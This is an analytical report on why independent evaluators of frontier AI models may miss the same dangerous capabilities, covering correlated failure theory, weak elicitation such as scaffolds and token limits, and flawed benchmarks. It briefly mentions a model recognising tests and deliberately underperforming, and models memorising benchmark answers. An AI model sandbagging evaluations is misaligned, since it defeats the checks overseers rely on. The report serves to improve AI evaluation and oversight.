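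This comparison favors the separate evaluators because it assumes that they are independent. If they already share 40% of their errors, they also fail simultaneously about 2% of the time, and the break-even value of S rises to about 8. The result also depends heavily on how much pooling lowers the error rate. If pooling lowers it only to 4%, the break-even value against independent evaluators is 1. If pooling doesn't lower it at all, any extra harm from simultaneous failure makes sharing the worse choice.

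Aircraft manufacturers have answered a similar question differently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes how Airbus used separately developed flight-control programs to do the same job on the A320, so that one design mistake would be less likely to disable them all. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because separate development would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which it considered an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Every team would inherit those mistakes, however carefully the company kept the teams apart. The equivalent for AI evaluators would be an attack scenario that omits the method a real attacker would use.

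In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, debugging makes each program more reliable but can also make the programs less diverse. Similarly, AI evaluators that compare notes and correct each other's methods may make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make may be more alike.

### Why separate organisations are not independent

Two evaluators can have different owners and staff, never speak to each other, and still miss the same things. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives the mathematical reason for the same problem in programs that separate teams write to one specification. Some inputs are harder than others for almost any programmer to handle correctly, so the programs tend to fail on the same ones.

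The same model works for evaluators. Imagine all the evaluators that someone could have set up to look for dangerous capabilities. For each capability, let θ be the proportion of them that would miss it. A capability that shows up in any simple test has a θ close to 0, and one that appears only after weeks of skilled work has a high θ. If you pick two evaluators separately and at random, the probability that both miss a given capability is θ × θ. Their misses are independent once you know θ for that capability, so learning that one evaluator missed it doesn't change the probability that the other did.

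But nobody knows in advance how hard a model's dangerous capabilities will be to find. The overall chance of a joint miss is the average of θ² across all the capabilities that might come up. If p is the average miss rate, then:

P(both miss) = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ)

Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much the difficulty varies between capabilities. It is zero if every capability is equally hard to find and positive otherwise. When it is positive, the probability that both evaluators miss a capability is higher than p², the probability if their misses were independent.

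Suppose half of all capabilities are easy and half are hard, and an evaluator misses the easy ones 2% of the time and the hard ones 38% of the time. The average miss rate is 20%, so the chance of a joint miss would be 4% if misses were independent. The variance in the miss rate adds 0.18², or 3.24 percentage points, so the actual chance is about 7.2%.

The difference arises because, if one evaluator has missed a capability, it is probably a hard one (the chance is 0.38 ÷ 0.40, or 95%). The second evaluator's chance of missing it then rises from 20% to about 36%. This happens even though the organisations have shared nothing, because they face the same problem. The result applies equally to two evaluators checking one model and to evaluators at two developers whose models have the same ability.

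The effect is larger when errors are rare and concentrated in a few hard cases. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003%. Because all the failures occur on the hard 1% of inputs, both actually fail on 0.37%. The second program eliminates only about a third of the failures. An evaluator with an excellent record on ordinary capabilities could similarly add little as a second opinion on unusual ones.

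The chance of a shared miss also depends on how people combine the evaluators' findings. Eckhardt and Lee studied programs that settle disagreements by majority vote, where adding programs makes an error more likely on any input that most programs get wrong. If 70% of evaluators would miss a capability, a majority of three would miss it 78% of the time, which is worse than relying on one. If a single detection is enough to raise the alarm, the capability goes unnoticed only when all three miss it, which happens 34% of the time.

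The single-detection rule suits inability claims, because one convincing demonstration is enough to refute them. It also causes more false alarms, because a mistake by any one evaluator can trigger safeguards. When SecureBio and Sequitur Research disagreed about how far GPT-6.2 had improved in biology, a developer looking for the majority view would have found a tie.

### The experiment with 27 programs

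Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They used 27 programs that students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, had written to one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment, and the researchers used a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of an extensively tested 28th program.

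Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect about 126 such inputs, given the failure rates that Knight and Leveson list for each program. Their test statistic was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

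Many of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. The common faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so working at a different university gave no obvious protection. Experience didn't obviously help either. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had several faults in common with others.

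Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an advocate of this kind of redundancy, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the programming had been too casual and the testing too light for a fair trial, and pointed to their own, more disciplined experiment with six programs. Of the 82 faults that its teams removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA experiment had not tested independence or published failure rates. They argued that counting identical faults is also the wrong test of independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. In their own data, some programs failed together because of faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code. They also cited a NASA-led study in which a team that included one of their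 critics studied 20 programs, using methods close to UCLA's, and again rejected independence.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. The critics could still be right that stricter methods would reduce the number of shared failures, but at the time no experiment had compared different methods on the same problem. The point about unrelated faults is perhaps the most worrying part of the dispute for AI evaluators. One evaluator may give a model too little time while another gives it poor tools, and both will miss an ability that needs ample time and good tools. A review that looked only for mistakes the two evaluators had in common would miss both faults.

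Redundancy still helped in the experiment. According to the reply, single programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and groups of three on an average of 0.004%. But Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so whoever picked a group could not have counted on getting an average one. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Testing an AI model is also a very different task from writing a small program.

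### Using different methods on purpose

Difficulty depends partly on how people work. A programming error that one language makes easy may be impossible in another, and an AI capability that a short automated test misses may be obvious to an expert who spends a week with the model. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to cover teams that have to use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each case, θA or θB. With average miss rates pA and pB, the chance of a joint miss becomes:

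P(both miss) = average of θA × θB = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative, which makes a joint miss less likely than it would be if the methods missed cases independently.

Suppose the second evaluator in the earlier example instead uses a method with the opposite strengths, so that it misses 2% of the capabilities that are hard for the first and 38% of those that are easy. Both evaluators still miss 20% on average. But every capability is now easy for one of them and hard for the other, so the chance that both miss it is 0.02 × 0.38, or about 0.8%. That chance would be 7.2% for two evaluators with the same strengths and 4% for independent ones. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common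 mode failures* reaches a similar conclusion about redundant hardware. If designers force the components to be diverse, the components can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would.

It is hard to find two methods where one is strong where the other is weak, and choosing different methods doesn't guarantee it. If a model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms, an automated evaluation and a trial with human experts may both underestimate it. Two methods whose difficulties are unrelated would have zero covariance, so the chance that both fail would be the same as if they failed independently. Littlewood and Miller offer some grounds for optimism, because in their model different decisions about method make different failures likely. They also found an optimal way to distribute different methods when one working version is enough, which corresponds to raising the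 alarm after a single detection. When two out of three versions have to work, they found no comparably simple rule without constraints that nobody could verify in practice.

A second evaluator with a slightly worse overall record can therefore be more useful to a developer than the best one available, if it finds what the first evaluator misses. In the example, an evaluator with the opposite strengths could miss 50% of the capabilities that are easy for the first, and the joint miss rate would still be only about 0.9%.

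### Several lines of argument for one claim

Dependence affects a single claim as well, because a safety case combines several pieces of evidence. Safety engineers call an argument "multi-legged" when two or more lines of evidence support the same conclusion, so that one can hold if another fails. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) proposes a way to combine them, using the example of a system supported by both testing and mathematical verification. If one line of evidence gives 75% confidence and the other 50%, and each bears fully on the conclusion, the remaining doubt is 25% × 50%, or 12.5%, so the combined confidence is 87.5%.

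Multiplying the doubts assumes that the two lines of evidence would fail for separate reasons. If every circumstance that undermines the stronger line also undermines the weaker one, the weaker line adds nothing and the doubt remains 25%. This could nearly be the case for an inability claim if the developer's own tests use the outside evaluator's questions, and a reader who multiplied the doubts would then be too confident.

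The effect is reversed when every step of an argument has to hold. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied a standard method to a small part of the cyber safety case by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues. This part had seven components, all necessary. A developer would need 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, which Barrett and colleagues expect to be very hard.

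The calculation treats the seven components as independent. If they tend to fail together, the target is easier to reach, and if they always fail together, 95% confidence in each is enough. Positive dependence reduces the chance of at least one false claim among four developers for the same reason. However the failures are related, the chance that at least one component fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is 7 × 0.7%, or 4.9%. There is no such reassurance for alternative lines of evidence, where ignoring dependence can make a case look much stronger than it is. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several diverse arguments for one claim might raise confidence, but they do so only to the extent that the arguments are actually diverse.

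### What anyone has measured

The 5% error rate, the 40% shared fraction, the 3% rate for pooled expertise and the spread of difficulty are all assumptions, because none of these studies estimates them for AI evaluators. Developers' reports contain many test scores, but calculating a miss rate requires knowing how often a model had an ability that the evaluation failed to show.

In a few cases, two groups of testers came to different conclusions about the same model, as OpenAI's experts and Irregular did about GPT-6 Astra's attacks on hardened targets. This may mean that the groups don't share all their blind spots. It doesn't show how many abilities both missed, because those would not appear in either report.

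The software researchers had the same difficulty in an easier setting. Littlewood and colleagues think θ is unlikely to be measurable for a new project, because measuring it would take many independently written programs and a project has only a few. For AI evaluators, the equivalent would be many separate organisations looking for the same capability in the same model, and some fields have only two or three such organisations.

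Very low rates of joint failure are especially hard to establish. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the failure rates life-critical software requires. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

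Evaluators could aim for the more modest goal of showing that two of them would both miss the same capability less than 2% of the time. By the same calculation, about 230 cases without a joint miss would give 99% confidence in that. Each case would need a model already known to have the capability being tested, and the cases would have to include a realistic mix of easy and hard capabilities. Repeating one test 230 times would show only how hard that one capability is to find.

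## How similar elicitation methods miss the same capabilities

Nobody knows how often evaluators miss a dangerous ability, but researchers have measured one cause, weak elicitation. Elicitation is the prompts, tools and computing power that testers use to get a model's best performance. Researchers change only the elicitation for a single model and measure how much its score changes. If a better method raises the score a lot, everyone who relied on the weaker method was underrating that model, and probably its competitors too. Most of these comparisons use ordinary tests of coding, mathematics or puzzle-solving. Among dangerous abilities, hacking has the best measurements.

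### The model and the questions

The public version of a model scores lower when it refuses tasks, and the developer decides whether an evaluator gets a version without refusals. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe evaluators' access to models as inconsistent and warn that limits on queries to a public model can leave an evaluator with too few runs for a reliable result. Evaluators with only public versions would underrate every developer's model, though by different amounts, because some models refuse more than others.

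Models also change during development. In spring 2026, UK AISI tested two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks to attack. It completed one of them, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator that tests any company's model before release risks seeing a weaker version than the one customers get.

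*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) cites audits in which irrelevant changes in wording affected the results even though the model's ability was the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice questions will give a misleading picture of the risk from models' knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The study did not test this prediction, since it measured how safely models behave and left weapons knowledge for later work. If the prediction is right, evaluators that all use multiple-choice questions could misjudge several developers' models at once.

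### The scaffold

A common scaffold is a simple loop called ReAct, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared ReAct with two more elaborate scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. It used five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One of the elaborate scaffolds divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the other made the model write a full plan before acting. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures.

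At the harder level, the strongest Anthropic model depended on its scaffold the most, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend on theirs less. The experiment has weaknesses, since ReAct had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and every model ran with its reasoning mode off. But an effect this large is not unusual. Starace cites an earlier comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a coding test with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

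The largest recent difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It doesn't test any dangerous ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model 62.7% with the Standard harness (another word for a scaffold) and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, with both scores published on the same day. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to summarise long histories (compaction).

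The two headline scores come from different settings for reasoning effort. The gap is wider when both harnesses use the "high" setting, where Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness. The best Standard run also cost more, at about $26,000, compared with about $19,000 for the run that scored 99.9%.

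OpenAI had found the reason some weeks earlier, while investigating a poor score by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

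The Standard harness may have held back Anthropic's models as well. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, whose official result is 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it needs independent confirmation. If it is correct, the same neutral harness missed most of what models from two competing developers could do.

### Tokens and attempts

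Evaluators limit how long a model can work, often by counting tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes. Until late 2025, a modest limit made little difference. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that many older models stopped making progress early, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost. This changed with the models released from November 2025. UK AISI and Irregular each ran private hacking tasks and found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks went unsolved until the institute raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

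Evaluators could start making the same error without changing their methods, because limits that had been reasonable became too low for the newest models from more than one developer at about the same time.

The limits also tend to hide the same tasks for every model. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that models need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, whichever company built the model. One of UK AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, but an evaluator with a limit of 10 million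 tokens would have concluded that neither model could do it.

An inability claim can depend on the token limit used in the test. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. It also finds that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. By that rule, the model would succeed about 17% of the time with 10 million tokens. If the pass mark were 20%, the developer could claim inability after a test at 10 million tokens but not after one at 50 million.

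The effect on UK AISI's summary measure is just as large. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models have an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. With 50 million, the estimated task length rises to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in the suite, as the institute described it in May, takes only 12 hours.

Larger budgets are affordable for a single run. UK AISI paid about $10 per run on average at the 50-million limit, and always less than $60. Testing becomes expensive when many tasks are each repeated several times.

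More tokens don't always help, and evaluators can use the same number in different ways. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by UK AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks outside hacking. They raised the token limit above the highest in common use, let the model submit further answers in the same run, and compared one long run with ten short ones that shared the same total token budget. The table gives the average gain in percentage points, except for HealthBench's first figure, which uses the test's own scale.

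| Test | Larger budget | Further answers in one run | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | +11.7 (1M to 10M tokens) | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 (64,000 to 5M) | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | +0.3 (16,000 to 10M) | +14.2 | +28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | +0.3 (16M to 30M) | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | +1.3 (7.3M to 10M) | +10.4 | +6.3 |

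No single elicitation method produces a model's highest score on every test. An evaluator that looked only at HealthBench could decide that long runs are a waste of money and then badly underrate models at mathematics. Splitting the budget into ten short runs raised scores on average, but it lowered the FrontierMath scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator that always split its budget this way would have underrated recent models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The FrontierMath figures are uncertain because they come from only 12 problems.

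The gains from letting the model give more answers may overstate what a real attacker could achieve. A problem counted as solved if any of the model's answers was right, and in half of the runs the model was told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra answers added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. A hacker gets similar feedback, because an attack on a computer either works or fails, but someone with a list of conflicting suggestions about biology has no such quick check. In other ways, the study probably understates what the models can do, because McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and did not tune it to each test.

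### Fine-tuning and the decision to stop

Clymer and colleagues wanted testers to fine-tune a model before calling it incapable. Some developers promise this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to fine-tune models on the ability being tested and to match the resources that attackers would have. The review scored this part of the company's policy 75% and recommended adding specifics, such as how much computing power the fine-tuning would use.

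Outside evaluators often cannot fine-tune the models they test. Fine-tuning requires the deepest of the three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues describe, and evaluators often have only the shallowest, which lets them send queries and read the replies. Outside tests at different developers therefore tend to leave out fine-tuning. The comparisons of scaffolds and budgets don't show how much ability this omission hides.

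An evaluator has to decide when a model has had a fair chance to succeed. UK AISI has released optstop, a free tool that keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Irregular has proposed looking at the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that work. This cost usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go to runs that have already failed, so an evaluator can look for the budget where it is lowest.

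These rules save money, but they cannot reveal an ability that appears only beyond the budgets an evaluator has tried. A model that fails every attempt at The Last Ones with 10 million tokens has a very stable score of zero and no cost per success to calculate. UK AISI now tests across several budgets and is developing a check on whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing.

Evaluators often have no time for more testing. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra's browser attack took 41 hours in all. If evaluators have time for only a few runs that long, a capable model can score zero.

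### How evaluators come to work alike

Short deadlines also push evaluators towards the same methods. Evaluators with only a few days are likely to use whatever already works, because designing new tests, debugging them and running them again takes longer.

Evaluators can often reuse free software that already works. UK AISI's Inspect comes with a default compaction method, and its companion library includes a standard ReAct scaffold for GAIA. Starace used that scaffold unchanged as the baseline, and McFadyen and colleagues kept the default compaction method. Default settings save a great deal of work and make results easier to reproduce, but their limitations carry over to the evaluation.

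Published guidance has a similar effect. The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues includes evidence that the developer followed best practices in its evaluation. This helps catch careless developers, but it doesn't help when the best practices themselves are inadequate. In early 2026, a developer could have followed the usual token limits and still underestimated its model's capabilities. Evaluators also have to explain an unusual method, when they could just cite the guidelines for a standard one.

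Developers also advise evaluators. OpenAI gave METR its Codex guide and, after the ARC-AGI-3 experiment, urged evaluators to use its newer programming interface, keep the model's reasoning and turn on compaction. Such advice is often worth taking because developers know their own models best. But an evaluator that relies on it will probably miss whatever the developer missed, so the outside test gives less independent support to the developer's claim.

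People who change employers, as Collin Burns did, can take methods with them too. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally pass on unwritten knowledge. They treat this as a risk to trade secrets, but testing habits can presumably spread the same way. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters, and the evidence for free software and short deadlines is stronger.

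### One scaffold, different errors

An evaluator that uses the same scaffold for every model can still underrate some models more than others. In Starace's experiment, the planner, actor and rater did better than ReAct on harder tasks with Anthropic's models, but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. An evaluator that used only ReAct would have underrated Anthropic's models the most. Tuning can also favour some models over others. Starace reports that METR once spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time on scaffolds for two models and put less work into the rest.

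Even a deliberately neutral setting can suit some models better than others. McFadyen and colleagues started compaction at 130,000 tokens because the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among their models was 200,000 tokens. Models with larger windows therefore had to start summarising their work earlier than necessary. The study doesn't show whether this lowered any scores.

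These differences make it less likely that one bad scaffold will make every developer's claim wrong. They also make comparisons misleading, because the model least suited to the scaffold will look the safest. The press made a related mistake with ARC-AGI-3. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

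Some evidence suggests that a general scaffold can be good enough. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding tools did no better than METR's usual scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on METR's software tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 results are still a reason to repeat the comparison with newer models.

Starace also cites Ndzomga's study of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which scores became harder to predict when the scaffold changed but the ranking of the models stayed stable. A stable ranking helps a customer choose the best model. It is much less useful for an inability claim, which compares a model's score with a fixed threshold, because the ranking can be correct even when all the scores are too low.

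### Comparable results and the speed of correction

Shared methods have advantages. UK AISI acknowledges that its limit of 2.5 million tokens and its simple scaffold understate what models can do, but it keeps them so that it can compare new models with older ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. Evaluators who use similar methods can also easily adopt each other's improvements.

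Some improvements have spread quickly. OpenAI published its criticism of the ARC-AGI-3 harness on July 29, 2026. Five weeks later, ARC Prize released Astra's results with both harnesses and promised to report both from then on. UK AISI published its findings on token limits in March and has since adopted larger budgets for its own tests and begun to share the work with foreign partners. CAISI has run an evaluation with controlled scaffolds and token budgets, which *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* recommends as a model for others.

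The delay before publication is more worrying. UK AISI dates the change in models' use of tokens to November 2025, about four months before it published the evidence. Between November and the end of February, Anthropic and OpenAI released at least six of the models that the institute later studied, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Any evaluator that kept to the usual token limits during those months probably underestimated the hacking ability of several of these models. Evaluators could all correct the error once the evidence was published, but by then the models were in use.

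Publishing a better method also doesn't ensure that people use it. In March, UK AISI found that evaluators did not consistently report their limits on tokens and time. Academic research is much further behind. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of papers that test language models. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on. The typical paper also tested models well below the best available at the time, and the gap was growing. Academics often have less money and access than professional evaluators, so the comparison is loose.

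Evaluators can report comparable results without settling for the weaker ones. ARC Prize now reports a neutral score alongside one from a harness that suits the model, and UK AISI uses a low token limit for its trend but up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges. A developer that wants to claim its model lacks a capability should rely on the higher figure, since attackers have no reason to accept the limits that make a comparison fair.

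A similar correction may also take longer for dangerous abilities than it did for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI investigated because its model had done surprisingly badly on a test where the company wanted a high score. On a test of hacking or biology, a low score supports the developer's claim that the model is safe, so the developer has less reason to look for a fault in the scaffold.

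## How shared tests and scoring rules spread one error

Better elicitation doesn't help if the test marks a model's correct answer as wrong. A faulty answer key, or a faulty formula for calculating the headline score, affects every developer whose model takes the test. Rerunning the test doesn't remove the error. The best-documented cases come from coding and mathematics, where auditors have checked the tasks one by one.

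### Two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Software engineers removed bad problems from an older set to make this one. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and other developers soon began reporting scores on it. OpenAI also tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework.

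OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that at least 59.4% still had flaws that could make a correct solution fail. Some hidden tests require details that the problem description omits. In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for work the description doesn't ask for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests cover three.

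About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the test could measure almost no further improvement in any company's model.

The benchmark also overstated what models could do. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find out whether they had seen the problems in training. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them shows that it remembered a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not. The two errors partly cancel in a total score, but an evaluator cannot know by how much.

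OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also adopted it, and writes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it did so partly to ground discussions of AI safety. CAIS ran every model with the same scaffold, which makes the comparison fairer but does not correct faults in the tasks.

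OpenAI then audited the new test too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test. It warned that flaws like these can distort safety cases.

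The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI considers about 30% of the benchmark's tasks broken. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% probably came from them. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, human reviewers chose as the main fault tests that check too little, which can let an incomplete fix pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models inflated their scores by copying solutions from the projects' version histories.

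### A mathematics test that understated every model

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, run by the research organisation Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI. The error in it went mainly in one direction. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version, released a month later, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

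Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of the models stayed similar. The old version had therefore underrated models from every developer. Comparing the models with each other could not have revealed this, because their order was about right.

### How a faulty test makes a capable model look incapable

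A test can reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones, and these faults have opposite effects. Let a be the share of tasks a model can really do, f the chance that the test rejects a correct solution, and g the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the faults are as common in easy tasks as in hard ones, then:

Reported score = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × g

Suppose that f is 30% and g is 10%. These numbers are illustrative, since the audits did not measure either rate.

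| Tasks the model can really do | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 46% |
| 100% | 70% |

The same test overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, because a strong model produces more correct solutions for the test to reject. If the pass mark is 50%, a model needs a real ability of about 67% to reach it, so a capable model between 50% and 67% would fail. Competing developers often release models of similar ability at about the same time, so several models could fall in that range together, and each developer would wrongly claim that its model lacks the capability for the same reason.

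How the developer chose the pass mark also matters. Human professionals who could do 50% of the tasks would score 40% on the same faulty test. If the developer used 40% as the pass mark, the model that scored 46% would count as capable, and the error would largely disappear. This works only if the faults affect people and models equally. A mark fixed in advance, such as 50% or 80%, does not correct for the faults.

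### From coding to dangerous capabilities

We can learn little from these audits about how many dangerous-capability tests have similar faults. The coding tasks came from discussions and code changes that programmers had written for each other, often with a lot of context left out, and OpenAI blames much of the trouble on this. Evaluators usually write hacking or biology tests specifically for evaluation, which may prevent some of these faults. But FrontierMath had faults even though expert mathematicians had written and checked its problems.

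The likely errors also depend on the type of scoring. A capture-the-flag challenge has one exact answer, so the scorer is unlikely to reject a correct submission, but a fault in the simulated network can still make the challenge impossible to complete. Biology questions with a fixed answer key are more like FrontierMath. An expert panel that grades plans can make mistakes that no automatic check would find.

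The coding results apply most directly to claims about AI research, where programming is much of the work. They apply less to a claim that a model cannot help make a weapon, because making one also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The 59.4% rate shouldn't be applied to any other test, or even to the rest of SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that one of its models often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests.

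Keeping the questions in dangerous-capability tests private prevents models from learning the answers, but it also makes errors harder to find because fewer people can check the questions. Some evaluators have many outside users who would complain about a bad coding task, but hardly any outsiders can see a classified question about biological weapons.

### One mistake in METR's statistics

Errors can also enter after the scoring. METR summarises a model's performance on software tasks as a time horizon. The 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve to the results from a single set of tasks:

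Chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns the result into a probability. The same curve puts the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, at h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Until 3 March 2026, METR's method included a penalty on steep curves that made every curve slightly too flat. METR (2026) reports that removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The most capable models succeed at most of the tasks in the set, so a flatter curve extends further before it falls to 50%. The mistake had tended to make weak models' 50% horizons too short, and it had generally made 80% horizons too short for both weak and strong models.

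The 80% horizon is very sensitive to the steepness, β. If a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6 and about 1.7 hours when β is 0.7.

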